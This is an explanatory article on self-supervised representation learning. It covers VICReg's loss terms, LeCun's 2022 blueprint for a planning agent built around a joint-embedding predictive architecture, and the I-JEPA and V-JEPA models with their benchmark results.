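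$$\mathrm{var}(U) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j} \max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(u^{j}) + 0.0001}\Bigr)$$

The covariance term charges pairs of components that rise and fall together, where $C(U)$ is the table of covariances between components:

$$\mathrm{cov}(U) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i \neq j} C(U)_{ij}^2$$

The total loss, with the weights Bardes and colleagues chose, is

$$L = 25\,s + 25\,[\mathrm{var}(U) + \mathrm{var}(V)] + \mathrm{cov}(U) + \mathrm{cov}(V)$$

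The table gives the weighted value of each term for three possible encoders, each of which maps four images to embeddings of two numbers. The two versions of each image get identical embeddings, so $s = 0$.

| Embeddings of the four images | Invariance | Variance | Covariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 49.5 | 0 | 49.5 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
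| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first encoder has collapsed, so each component has a variance of zero. Its standard deviation in the formula is therefore $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$, and its penalty is 0.99 out of a possible 1. With a weight of 25 on each of the two branches, the total variance penalty is 49.5. The second encoder's outputs vary enough to avoid this penalty, but its second number only repeats the first, and it gives the first and second images the same output. The third encoder uses both numbers and separates all four images.

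Bardes and colleagues found it crucial to use the standard deviation instead of the variance. The gradient of the variance shrinks toward zero as the embeddings get closer together, so training would stop pushing them apart when they are close to collapsing.

Barlow Twins uses the diagonal of a single cross-correlation matrix both to keep the two versions of an input alike and to keep each component varying. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) points out that VICReg's variance term is close to Barlow Twins' first term but serves a different purpose. In VICReg, only the invariance term compares the two versions, so each branch has its own protection against collapse and the two encoders can differ. One could process images and the other text, or, in a JEPA, one could process the present and the other the future.

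Barlow Twins and VICReg miss some kinds of redundancy because they decorrelate components only in pairs, as *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) notes for Barlow Twins. For example, if the last encoder in the table also output a third number equal to the product of the first two, the loss would stay at zero because the third number is uncorrelated with either of them, yet it would add no information. VICReg tries to reduce such dependencies by passing the representations through an extra network, the expander, before computing the loss.

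The distortions also determine what an encoder learns to ignore. Both methods recolor images at random and train the encoder to give the original and the recolored copy the same embedding. This helps it recognize a cat under different lighting, but a planner that has to tell a red traffic light from a green one needs the color. In 2022, LeCun proposed a partial remedy for JEPA, which was to train it to predict relevant quantities as well, though its designers would have to know in advance which quantities those are.

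### The dispute over contrastive learning

Regularized training did well on ImageNet but was not clearly the best method. The table, from Bardes and colleagues' comparison, gives the accuracy of a simple classifier on frozen representations and, where available, the accuracy after further training with labels for only 1% of the images.

| Method | How it avoids collapse | Frozen encoder | 1% of labels |
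|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | wrong pairs | 69.3% | 48.3% |
| InfoMin Aug | wrong pairs | 73.0% | – |
| Barlow Twins | regularizer | 73.2% | 55.0% |
| VICReg | regularizer | 73.2% | 54.8% |
| BYOL | slowly updated copy of the network | 74.3% | 53.2% |
| SwAV (with extra crops) | balanced clusters | 75.3% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary training with labels | not needed | 76.5% | 25.4% |

VICReg beat SimCLR by 4 points but beat InfoMin Aug, a contrastive method with better-chosen distortions, by only 0.2. Training recipes differ between methods, so the loss may not account for all of the gap to SimCLR. DeepMind's BYOL did better than VICReg on the frozen test, although Bardes and colleagues wrote that nobody fully understood why BYOL did not collapse. They could claim that VICReg had a simple, explicit safeguard against collapse and matched most of its rivals.

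Contrastive training also had a theoretical justification. InfoNCE was presented as a way to maximize the mutual information between $x$ and $y$, meaning how much one reveals about the other. LeCun's slides made a similar claim for VICReg, but *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, still called VICReg's basic mechanisms "unexplored". The paper connected the loss to mutual information under stated assumptions.

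Contrastive methods and VICReg are also closer mathematically than the argument suggests. A batch of embeddings can be written as a grid with one row per image and one column per component. Taking the dot product of each row with every row, including itself, then squaring the results and adding them up always gives the same total as doing this with the columns. In the VICReg table, both totals are 64 for the second encoder and 32 for the third. If the length of each row and column stays fixed, making the columns less alike therefore also makes the rows less alike. Contrastive methods work on the rows and VICReg on the columns, which is what LeCun meant when he called VICReg "contrastive over components". InfoNCE uses exponentials instead of squares, so the losses are related but not identical.

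A contrastive method that compares all pairs in a batch of 2,048 images makes about 4 million comparisons. VICReg, a regularized method, uses embeddings with 8,192 components, so its covariance matrix has about 67 million entries. That number grows with the square of the embedding size, not exponentially, and VICReg does not depend on a large batch. LeCun's preference for regularized training is therefore reasonable, but the exponential growth he warned of in contrastive methods is a worst case that does not appear in the ImageNet results.

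In the 2022 paper, LeCun wrote that contrastive and non-contrastive methods are compatible and that one model can use both. The boundary between them was not always clear. The 2021 Meta AI post lists the second version of MoCo, a FAIR method, as non-contrastive, whereas the VICReg paper and the 2022 paper class MoCo as contrastive.

Researchers are still improving the regularizers. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) extends VICReg to make its representations more informative. SIGReg, which LeCun helped develop for later JEPAs, controls more of the embeddings' distribution than their variances and covariances. FAIR's main image and video models prevented collapse with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, much as BYOL does, rather than with wrong pairs or VICReg.

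## The 2022 blueprint for an autonomous agent

Regularized joint embedding gave LeCun a way to train an encoder that ignores unpredictable detail. In June 2022 he posted a 62-page position paper on OpenReview with a plan for a whole agent built around such an encoder. He wanted to work out how a machine can learn mostly by watching, since trial and error in the real world is slow and dangerous; how it can reason with methods that suit gradient-based training; and how it can plan at several levels of detail.

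### The six modules

The agent has six modules. Suppose a household robot has to carry a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room.

- Perception encodes the camera images as a state, $s[0] = \mathrm{Enc}(x)$, which should include the bottle and the doorway but can leave out the wallpaper.
- The world model fills in what the cameras miss, such as a table behind the door, and predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions.
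- The cost module turns a state into a single number, the energy, which LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort.
- The actor proposes actions, improves them and sends them to the motors.
- The short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states along with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task.

Perception passes the current state to the world model, and the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module scores them. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in its input would change its output. Chaining these calculations from the cost back through the world model shows which way to change each action to lower the cost. When the actor has a good plan, it sends the first action to the motors, and the cameras capture the result.

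LeCun gives the agent only one world model, which the configurator adjusts slightly for each task. A household robot could use the same general model of the house to carry bottles and mop floors, so what it learns from one task would help with the other. The configurator could adjust the model by feeding extra tokens to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The drawback of a single model is that the agent can plan only one task at a time, as people seem to.

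Moving the bottle changes the bottle, the kitchen and the dining room, but nothing else in the house. LeCun therefore suggests a memory with one entry per object or place, so that the world model rewrites only the entries an action affects. To store a new description $r$, the memory compares a query with the key of each entry $j$. This gives a match weight $c_j$ between 0 and 1, and the stored description $m_j$ becomes

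$$m_j \leftarrow c_j\, r + (1 - c_j)\, m_j$$

An entry with a weight of 0 stays the same, and one with a weight of 1 is replaced by the new description. If the query matches no key, the memory adds an entry.

### The cost and the critic

The cost has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost $IC$, and a trainable part, the critic $TC$:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

$$IC(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s), \qquad TC(s) = \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

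Designers write the intrinsic terms, and training never changes them. LeCun's examples for a robot include terms that respond to excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery, terms that drive it to stand up and explore, and a term that makes people's pain unpleasant to it. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, which determine what the agent concentrates on.

Suppose the robot's battery is low and it compares two plans. Delivering the bottle first would leave a battery cost of 3 and a task cost of 0, while recharging first would leave a battery cost of 0 and a task cost of 4. With both weights at 1, the robot delivers the bottle first, because 3 is less than 4. If the configurator doubles the battery weight, the total for delivering first rises to 6, so the robot recharges first.

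LeCun wants the intrinsic terms to be immutable so that the agent cannot drift toward bad behavior, but a configurator that can change their weights can still alter their influence. He warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, and he sees more room for flexibility in the critic.

LeCun considers writing an objective much simpler and more robust than programming each behavior. If a chair blocks the doorway, for example, a robot with a programmed route is stuck, while a planner can look for another route. The agent can also learn from human demonstrations, either by copying an expert's actions directly or by inferring an objective that would explain them and adding it to the critic.

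The critic accounts for consequences that lie beyond the planner's horizon. The memory stores each time $\tau$ with the state $s_\tau$ and its intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the agent retrieves a state and the intrinsic cost recorded $\delta$ steps later, then minimizes

$$\left\| IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \right\|^2$$

Suppose the robot is far from its charger at step 100 with 5% of its battery left. The intrinsic cost is still 0, but at step 400 the battery runs out and the cost is 10. With $\delta = 300$, training moves the critic's output for the earlier state toward 10. A planner that plans only 20 steps ahead will avoid that state, even though nothing goes wrong within 20 steps. The memory can also hold states that the world model predicted, so errors in the world model can affect the critic.

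In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost is a known function, so the agent can compute the cost of a state it has only imagined. In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward and the agent discovers it only by acting. LeCun used this difference to dispute *Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues. LeCun's agent would learn mostly by predicting what it observes, and reward would play a relatively minor role.

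LeCun also concluded that agents of this kind would inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. Pain and hunger would come from the intrinsic cost, and fear or elation from the critic's predictions. He declined to speculate on whether such an agent could be conscious.

### Reactive and planned action

An agent can act in two ways, which LeCun compares to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. In Mode-1, a policy network maps the state to an action, $a[0] = A(s[0])$, without using the world model or the cost. An agent with only this mode would have to improve by trying slightly different actions in the real world and comparing their costs, because it can't calculate gradients through the real world. LeCun calls this trial and error slow and potentially dangerous.

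Mode-2 is model-predictive control with a learned model and a partly learned cost:

1. Perception encodes the current scene as $s[0]$.
2. The actor proposes actions $a[0], \dots, a[T-1]$.
3. The world model predicts each next state, $s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states, $J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower $J$, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the plan is good enough.
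6. The actor carries out the first action or first few actions, and the agent starts again with a new observation.
7. The memory stores the states and costs for training the critic.

Consider a robot on a straight track that starts at position 0 and has to reach position 6 in two moves. Let each action be the distance it moves, and let the cost be its squared distance from the goal after each move:

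$$J = (a_0 - 6)^2 + (a_0 + a_1 - 6)^2$$

The actor first proposes the actions (1, 1). The world model predicts positions 1 and 2, so the cost is $25 + 16 = 41$. The gradient is the rate at which the cost changes with each action:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_0} = 2(-5) + 2(-4) = -18, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial a_1} = 2(-4) = -8$$

Both gradients are negative, so larger actions would lower the cost. The first action has the steeper gradient because it affects both positions. A gradient step of size 0.1 adds 1.8 to the first action and 0.8 to the second, which gives (2.8, 1.8). The predicted positions are now 2.8 and 4.6, and the cost is $10.24 + 1.96 = 12.2$. Another step gives (3.72, 2.08) and lowers the cost to about 5.2. With enough steps the plan approaches (6, 0), which takes the robot to the goal in one move and has a cost of zero.

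A real robot has to limit its effort, which an intrinsic cost can express. If the cost also includes $a_0^2 + a_1^2$, the best plan is (3.6, 1.2), which stops at 4.8, short of the goal. But the robot makes only the first move of each plan before replanning, so it covers 60% of the remaining distance each time and gets within 0.4 of the goal after three moves.

Gradient descent works here because the cost is smooth and has only one minimum. When the agent must choose between separate options, such as passing a table on the left or the right, gradient descent may lead to the worse one. For such problems, LeCun suggests other search methods, such as dynamic programming or tree search.

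Planning takes a lot of computation because it runs the world model many times, so LeCun proposes training the policy network to imitate the planner. The agent plans in Mode-2, then adjusts the policy $A$ to reduce the difference between its output and the planned action in each state. On the track, if effort isn't penalized, the best action from position $s$ is $6 - s$. A policy that has learned this rule can act without simulation. But the rule assumes a goal of 6, so if the goal moves to 9, the policy will keep sending the agent to 6 until the configurator adjusts it or the agent plans again.

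The policy's output can also serve as the planner's starting proposal, which shortens the search. An agent can run many policies at once, so a robot that has practiced walking could walk in Mode-1 while it uses its single world model to plan something else.

### The JEPA as a world model

LeCun expected the design and training of the world model to be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades, and JEPA is his proposal for it. Two encoders turn an observed input $x$ and a target $y$ into representations $s_x$ and $s_y$. A predictor estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$, with help from a latent variable $z$. The energy is the prediction error, measured by a distance $D$:

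$$E(x, y, z) = D\bigl(s_y,\; \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\bigr), \qquad F(x, y) = \min_z E(x, y, z)$$

When a planner uses the model, $x$ is the present, $y$ is the future, and the predictor also takes an action as input. LeCun gives JEPA two ways to allow for several possible futures: the encoder can discard details that are hard to predict, and a latent variable can represent the uncertainty that remains. For a car approaching a fork in the road, the encoder can leave out the moving leaves, so the latent variable needs to represent only whether the car goes left or right.

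Training has four aims:

1. $s_x$ should contain as much information as possible about $x$.
2. $s_y$ should contain as much information as possible about $y$.
3. $s_y$ should be easy to predict from $s_x$.
4. $z$ should contain as little information as possible.

The first two aims guard against collapse, and VICReg is one way to enforce them. The fourth keeps the predictor from copying its prediction from $z$.

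The aims also conflict, because the first two favor keeping details such as individual leaves and the third favors dropping them. LeCun wrote that the encoder and predictor architectures implicitly determine what gets left out. A developer therefore cannot tell from the loss alone whether the representation will contain what a task needs. Predictions are also hard to inspect visually, because a JEPA has no decoder that turns representations back into images.

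LeCun hypothesized that learning to predict video would teach such a model basic physics in stages. Representing depth would help it predict how a scene looks from a slightly different viewpoint. Depth would also make it easier to separate objects from their background, and recognizing objects would make it easier to learn that they continue to exist when hidden.

### Hierarchical JEPA and the commute

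LeCun proposed stacking JEPAs because predictions further into the future have to leave out more detail. The lowest JEPA makes detailed short-term predictions. The next takes the lower one's representations as input, drops more detail and predicts further ahead. For example, a driver can predict the car's path over the next few seconds from the planned movements of the wheel and pedals. Over half an hour, other cars and traffic lights make the exact path unpredictable, but the driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive.

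LeCun's example of hierarchical planning is a commute to work. It breaks down into driving to the station, catching a train and so on. Driving to the station means leaving the house, starting the car and driving. Leaving the house means standing up, walking to the door and opening it, and so on down to muscle commands. Nobody could plan all the muscle commands in advance, because they depend on obstacles the commuter has not yet seen. For an hour's commute, a single-level planner that chose a command every millisecond would also have to choose 3.6 million of them before the commuter stood up.

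In the two-level version, the upper encoder computes $s_2[0] = \mathrm{Enc}_2(s[0])$, and the actor searches for a few high-level actions that minimize the cost of the final high-level state. Each high-level action is a condition that becomes a cost for the lower level, which searches for detailed actions that satisfy it. For the commuter, the conditions might be "in the car by 8:00" and "at the station by 8:20". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes, where one condition could be that the ingredients are properly mixed.

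Planning strictly from the top down can fail if the upper level sets a condition that the lower level cannot meet. If the car won't start, for example, the commuter can't drive to the station by 8:20. LeCun preferred to optimize both levels together, so that the high cost of the unmet condition would count against the whole plan and the upper level might choose a taxi instead.

The plan also has to allow for several futures at each level. LeCun saw no conceptual difference between an action and a latent variable, since the actor has to explore possible values of both. The actor picks actions that lower the cost and tries out plausible values for the latent variables. In a game, it should consider the latent values that are worst for the agent, because the opponent will choose those.

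With two possible values of $z$ at each step, 20 steps give about a million futures, so the agent must sample or prune them. It can then choose the plan with the lowest average cost, or it can also penalize variation in cost. Suppose one plan always has a cost of 10, while another has a cost of 0 in nine futures out of ten and 90 in the tenth. The second has the lower average, 9, but an agent that penalizes variation enough will choose the first.

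### What LeCun claimed as new and what he left open

LeCun wrote in the prologue that others had already formulated almost all of the paper's ideas and that he claimed priority for none. Later in the paper, he listed what were "perhaps" its main original contributions: an overall architecture whose modules are all differentiable, hierarchical JEPA, a family of non-contrastive training methods, and the use of hierarchical JEPA to plan under uncertainty.

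LeCun compared the paper to an argument for building rockets, telling ZDNET, "I can't give you the details of how we build rockets" (*Meta's AI guru LeCun*). *Yann LeCun has a bold new vision for the future of AI* (Heikkilä and Heaven, 2022) said he raised as many questions as he answered.

The proposal's largest gap is the configurator, which LeCun called the "most mysterious" part. It is supposed to split a complex task into subgoals and prepare the agent for each, but he did not specify how it would learn to do this. The upper levels of a hierarchical JEPA offer a partial answer, because they find subgoals by search. But to train them, someone has to decide what counts as a high-level action, since video of a commuter, for example, is not labeled "go to the station".

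Several other questions also remained open:

- How should training limit the information in the latent variable? LeCun suggested making it discrete, low-dimensional, sparse or noisy, but did not know which would work best.
- How should the agent explore alternative interpretations of what it sees? People switch between them spontaneously when they look at a Necker cube, a line drawing that one can see in two ways, but the paper describes no such mechanism.
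- How should the memory represent beliefs about the world during complex planning?
- How much can an agent learn by watching? It can also look around, watch others act, move its sensors or act itself, and LeCun did not know how much each contributes.

Meta AI's February preview had also listed the critic's training as undefined. By June, LeCun had filled that gap, at least on paper, with the simple loss given above.

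### Earlier learned models and the dispute over credit

Planning with a learned model was an old idea by 2022. In 1990 Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow trained one network to predict how a truck moves when it backs up, then trained a second to steer the truck by passing gradients through the first. *The Eighty-Year Argument*, DeSegur's blog essay on the history of world models, traces the idea from there to systems such as PlaNet, Dreamer and MuZero, which learned to plan or act with deep networks.

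| System | What its model learns to predict | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) | Compressed video frames | A small policy trained inside the model's simulation |
| PlaNet (2019) | Latent states from which it can rebuild the frames | Search with the cross-entropy method |
| Dreamer (2020) | The same | A policy and critic trained through the model |
| MuZero (2020) | Good moves, game results and rewards | Tree search |
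| LeCun's plan (2022) | Representations of future inputs | Search, then a policy trained on its results |

DeepMind's MuZero came closest to LeCun's plan in some respects, though LeCun did not cite it. It mastered Go, chess and shogi without being told the rules, never predicts an image of the board, and trains its policy on the results of its own search, much as LeCun proposed. But MuZero learns from game results, so its representation only has to capture what helps it win that game. A JEPA learns without rewards, by predicting observations, so the same world model could serve many tasks, though its representation might lack something that a particular task requires.

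LeCun cited earlier work on hierarchical planning. In a 2014 paper, Greg Wayne and Larry Abbott stacked trained predictive models so that upper ones set goals for lower ones. Director, a 2022 system, learned a hierarchical world model through reinforcement learning. LeCun still called hierarchical planning largely unsolved.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked on neural world models since 1990, objected on OpenReview in July 2022 that LeCun had restated work from 1990 to 2015 without citing it. The paper's reference list includes Schmidhuber's 2018 papers with David Ha but none of his work from the 1990s. LeCun declined to get into a "sterile dispute" and pointed to researchers who had trained neural world models in the late 1980s, before Schmidhuber. In April 2026, after a similar complaint, LeCun wrote, "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen."

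Schmidhuber claims more specifically that JEPA is "essentially identical" to a system he and Daniel Prelinger presented in 1992. They trained two networks on related inputs so that each produced an informative representation that matched the other's. One term of their loss reduced the distance between the two outputs, and another kept the outputs for different inputs apart, in one version by maximizing variance. These terms have much the same functions as VICReg's invariance and variance terms. DeSegur concludes that Schmidhuber published the basic pattern first and that LeCun's paper does not cite it. He also concludes that LeCun built a research program on a pattern that Schmidhuber had tested with very small networks on a stereo-vision task. DeSegur considers it partly a question of values whether LeCun rehashed the idea or realized it.

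The 1992 loss resembles only part of the 2022 plan. It matches two representations directly, without a latent variable for alternative futures or an action for a planner to vary. LeCun also credited a similar 1992 network, Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton's model for stereo images, as the first non-contrastive joint-embedding architecture.

Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, made a different complaint. He listed criticisms of deep learning that LeCun had made in interviews and that Marcus himself had published in 2018, in a paper LeCun called "mostly wrong" at the time. That dispute is about what is wrong with current AI rather than the design of the agent.

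### What researchers have built since

Perception and the world model have advanced most. FAIR trained encoders on images and video, and then predictors that take a robot's actions as input. LeWorldModel (2026) trained the encoder and predictor together. In spring 2026 DeSegur wrote that nobody had yet built a hierarchical JEPA. Zhang and colleagues at AMI Labs have since trained the stacked world models that planned in the simulated ant maze. The planners in RoboJEPA and LeWorldModel still lack the latent variable and predict only one outcome for each sequence of actions, so they can't weigh the risk that a car at the fork will turn the other way.

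These systems implement the actor's planning mode, searching for actions much as LeCun's 2022 paper describes. RoboJEPA's memory is a short history of frames, whereas LeCun wanted one that an agent could update object by object.

RoboJEPA and LeWorldModel use a much simpler cost module than the one in the paper. They score a plan by how close its predicted result comes to a goal image, with no critic or fixed drives. DeSegur counts intrinsic motivation among the unrealized parts of the blueprint. In a conversation in *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discussed how curiosity could work. An agent would estimate how reliable its predictions are, try actions whose outcomes it is unsure of, and correct its model when it is wrong. LeCun compared this to infants throwing toys from a highchair to see whether they fall, and presented it as something future systems should be able to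 do.

None of these robot planners has a configurator, so a person supplies the goal image and chooses how far ahead the agent plans. In the same conversation, LeCun described how the levels of a hierarchical model would divide up prediction, but said that deciding which level to use for a given problem "is a different story".

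## I-JEPA and V-JEPA: learning from images and video, and tests of physical understanding

FAIR's first systems after the 2022 paper covered only the perception part of the blueprint. I-JEPA (2023) learned from still images, and V-JEPA (2024) learned from video. Neither takes actions as input, so a planner could not use either as a world model. FAIR built them to test whether an encoder learns more by predicting representations than by predicting pixels.

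### Predicting the hidden parts of an image

Assran and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, built I-JEPA from vision transformers. These networks cut an image into small square patches and compute a representation of each patch that can draw on all the others. One training step goes as follows:

1. The program picks four target blocks at random positions, each covering 15% to 20% of the image.
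2. It picks a context block covering at least 85% of the image and removes every patch that also lies in a target block. On average, about a quarter of the image's patches remain.
3. The context encoder turns these remaining patches into representations.
4. A second network, the target encoder, receives the whole image and outputs a representation $s_j$ of every patch $j$.
5. A smaller network, the predictor, takes the context encoder's output and the positions of the missing patches, and outputs a prediction $\hat s_j$ for each of them.

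The loss adds up the squared errors in each target block $B_i$ and averages over the four blocks:

$$L = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{i=1}^{4} \sum_{j \in B_i} \|\hat s_j - s_j\|^2$$

If a target block covers a bird's back, I-JEPA's predictor only has to output what the target encoder retains about that region. To see what the predictions contained, Assran and colleagues trained a separate network to turn them into pictures. The pictures showed a bird's back in the right pose, but the fine detail and background varied between samples, so the predictions contained little information about them.

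I-JEPA selects the target blocks after the target encoder has processed the full image, an order that Assran and colleagues call crucial. The representation of a patch on the bird's back can therefore reflect that the patch belongs to a bird, which would be hard to tell from the block alone.

The shape of the blocks matters as much. With labels for 1% of ImageNet, a small encoder trained with the scheme above reached 54.2% accuracy, compared with between 15.5% and 20.2% for three other ways of hiding patches. I-JEPA doesn't need the hand-designed crops and color changes that VICReg does, but its designers still had to find masks that worked well.

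### The moving-average target encoder

Unlike VICReg, I-JEPA has no explicit penalty against collapse. It relies instead on how the target encoder gets its weights. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the loss, but treats the target encoder's output as fixed. After each step, the target encoder's weights $\bar\theta$ move slightly toward the context encoder's weights $\theta$:

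$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

With $\alpha = 0.998$, a change in the context encoder takes about 350 steps to carry over halfway to the target encoder.

To see why this helps, suppose a target block hides a ball, and the target encoder outputs 1 if the ball is on the left and $-1$ if it is on the right. The visible part of the image contains a shadow that shows which side the ball is on. If the context encoder keeps the shadow, the predictor can be right every time. If it drops the shadow, the predictor can do no better than guess a value such as 0, which is always off by 1. Keeping this information therefore lowers the loss. If training could also adjust the targets, it could lower the loss by moving both targets to 0, which would be collapse.

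In the V-JEPA paper, *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) give a short derivation of this idea. If the predictor is always optimal for the current encoder, the encoder can reduce the prediction error only by capturing more information about the video. They hypothesize that the slowly updated target keeps the predictor close to optimal by giving it time to catch up.

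This makes collapse unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The target encoder is a moving average of the context encoder, so if the context encoder's outputs shrink, the targets eventually shrink too. Once both networks output a constant, the loss is zero and nothing in training pushes them out of that state. Collapse is also hard to detect from the loss, which falls both when predictions improve and when the targets become trivial. LeCun and others later replaced the moving average with an explicit regularizer.

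### I-JEPA against pixel reconstruction

Assran and colleagues compared I-JEPA mainly with the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides patches of an image and reconstructs their pixels. With encoders of the same size, a simple classifier on I-JEPA's frozen representations reached 79.3% accuracy on ImageNet after 300 passes through the training images, while MAE reached 77.2% after 1,600 passes. When the classifiers had labels for only 1% of the images, about 13 per category, I-JEPA scored 73.3% and MAE 71.5%. With larger images and all the labels, I-JEPA reached 81.1%, matching iBOT, the best method in the comparison among those that use hand-designed distortions.

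Training the I-JEPA encoder took less than 72 hours on 16 graphics processors. Assran and colleagues say this is less than a tenth of the computation MAE needs. They also write that I-JEPA needs about a fifth as many training steps and that each step takes 7% longer, which would put its computation closer to a fifth of MAE's.

The best evidence that the choice of target matters comes from a test in which the researchers changed the target but kept the same type of encoder. With 1% of the labels, an encoder trained to predict representations scored 66.9%, while one trained for longer to predict pixels scored 40.7%. But discarding detail made I-JEPA worse than MAE at counting objects in computer-generated scenes, scoring 86.7% to MAE's 90.5%.

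### V-JEPA and video

Neighboring video frames are nearly identical, so a network could fill a hole in one frame by copying from the next. To prevent this, Bardes and colleagues hid the same regions in all 16 frames of a clip of about three seconds, covering around 90% of it. V-JEPA otherwise trains much like I-JEPA:

$$L = \left\| \mathrm{Pred}\bigl(\mathrm{Enc}(x), \Delta_y\bigr) - \overline{\mathrm{Enc}}(y) \right\|_1$$

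Here $x$ is the visible part of the clip, $y$ is the hidden part, and $\overline{\mathrm{Enc}}$ is the moving-average encoder. The predictor also receives $\Delta_y$, the positions of the hidden patches. These positions take the place of the latent variable in the 2022 blueprint, but they cannot represent alternative futures because they are known in advance.

The team trained V-JEPA on two million public videos and compared it with three methods that reconstruct pixels. The table gives the accuracy of a small classifier trained on top of each frozen encoder. The encoders are similar in size. Kinetics-400 tests whether the classifier can name an activity, such as kayaking, and Something-Something-v2 tests whether it can name a motion, such as uncovering an object.

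| Method | Clips or images processed in training | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something-v2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMAE | 2,400 million | 65.6% | 60.6% | 75.1% |
| Hiera | 770 million | 75.5% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| VideoMAE | 410 million | 77.8% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| V-JEPA | 270 million | 80.8% | 69.5% | 74.8% |

V-JEPA got better results on video than large pixel-prediction models with less training, and Bardes and colleagues estimate that it trained about twice as fast. But the methods differed in their training videos as well as in what they predicted. For a fairer test, the team trained two identical encoders on the same videos for the same number of steps, one to predict representations and the other to predict pixels. With the encoders frozen, predicting representations gave 73.7% accuracy against 68.6% on Kinetics-400, but only 66.2% against 66.0% on Something-Something-v2.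 When the team then trained the whole network further with labels, the Kinetics gap shrank to 0.2 points.

V-JEPA also needed fewer labels. With 5% of the Something-Something-v2 labels, about 48 examples per category, the largest V-JEPA reached 54.0% accuracy, against 41.4% for VideoMAE and 28.0% for its larger successor, VideoMAEv2. DINOv2, an image encoder also from Meta, was better at tasks that depend on appearance, scoring 86.2% on ImageNet against 77.4% for the largest V-JEPA. On Something-Something-v2, where a single frame is rarely enough to identify the action, V-JEPA scored 72.2% and DINOv2 scored 50.6%.

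These encoders learned by filling in missing parts of a clip, usually from visible material both earlier and later in it. Planning requires predicting the future, but this kind of training produced a worse encoder. When Bardes and colleagues restricted the visible part to the first 12 of the 16 frames, accuracy on Something-Something-v2 fell from 67.4% to 63.6%. With only the first six frames, it fell to 49.8%.

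### Surprise as a test of physics

In the 2022 paper, LeCun hypothesized that learning to predict video would teach a model basic physics, such as that objects continue to exist when hidden. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on V-JEPA with a method from infant research. Psychologists show an infant two nearly identical scenes, one of them physically impossible, and treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both scenes but reappears in only one.

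For a network, Garrido and colleagues defined surprise as the error of its prediction. V-JEPA receives the first frames of a video, predicts the representations of the next frames, and then encodes the frames that actually follow:

$$S = \left\| \mathrm{Pred}\bigl(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{past})\bigr) - \overline{\mathrm{Enc}}(\text{future}) \right\|_1$$

The window slides along the video, and the surprise scores are averaged. V-JEPA gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher average, so guessing gives 50%. In energy-based models, $S$ is the energy of a past and a future, so the test checks whether impossible futures have higher energy. V-JEPA had no extra training for the test.

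V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes, 66% on GRASP, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2 and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did only slightly better than untrained networks. The language models cannot produce a surprise score, so the team gave them a different task, showing them both videos and asking which one was impossible. Garrido and colleagues wrote that the results do not mean language models or pixel predictors cannot learn intuitive physics.

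The average scores hide large differences between kinds of physical event. In a version of V-JEPA trained only on tutorial videos, the team found these results:

- On GRASP, it recognized violations of support, such as an object that stays up with nothing under it, 98.1% of the time. Untrained networks managed 58.4%.
- It did significantly better than untrained networks on object permanence in all three benchmarks.
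- It did no better than untrained networks on collisions or color constancy in GRASP, or on solidity (whether objects pass through each other) in either GRASP or InfLevel-lab.

A robot that must not hit people most needs to understand collisions and solidity. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, that V-JEPA's clips of three to four seconds may be too short, or that an agent may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

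Their training experiments had more favorable results. An encoder with 115 million parameters still scored over 85% on IntPhys. A model trained on just 128 hours of tutorial videos scored over 70% on every property the team checked. A young child is awake for that long in about 12 days, but training repeated the videos about 2,000 times. The choice of masks mattered less than it had for activity recognition, and masks that hid the future did slightly worse than masks that did not.

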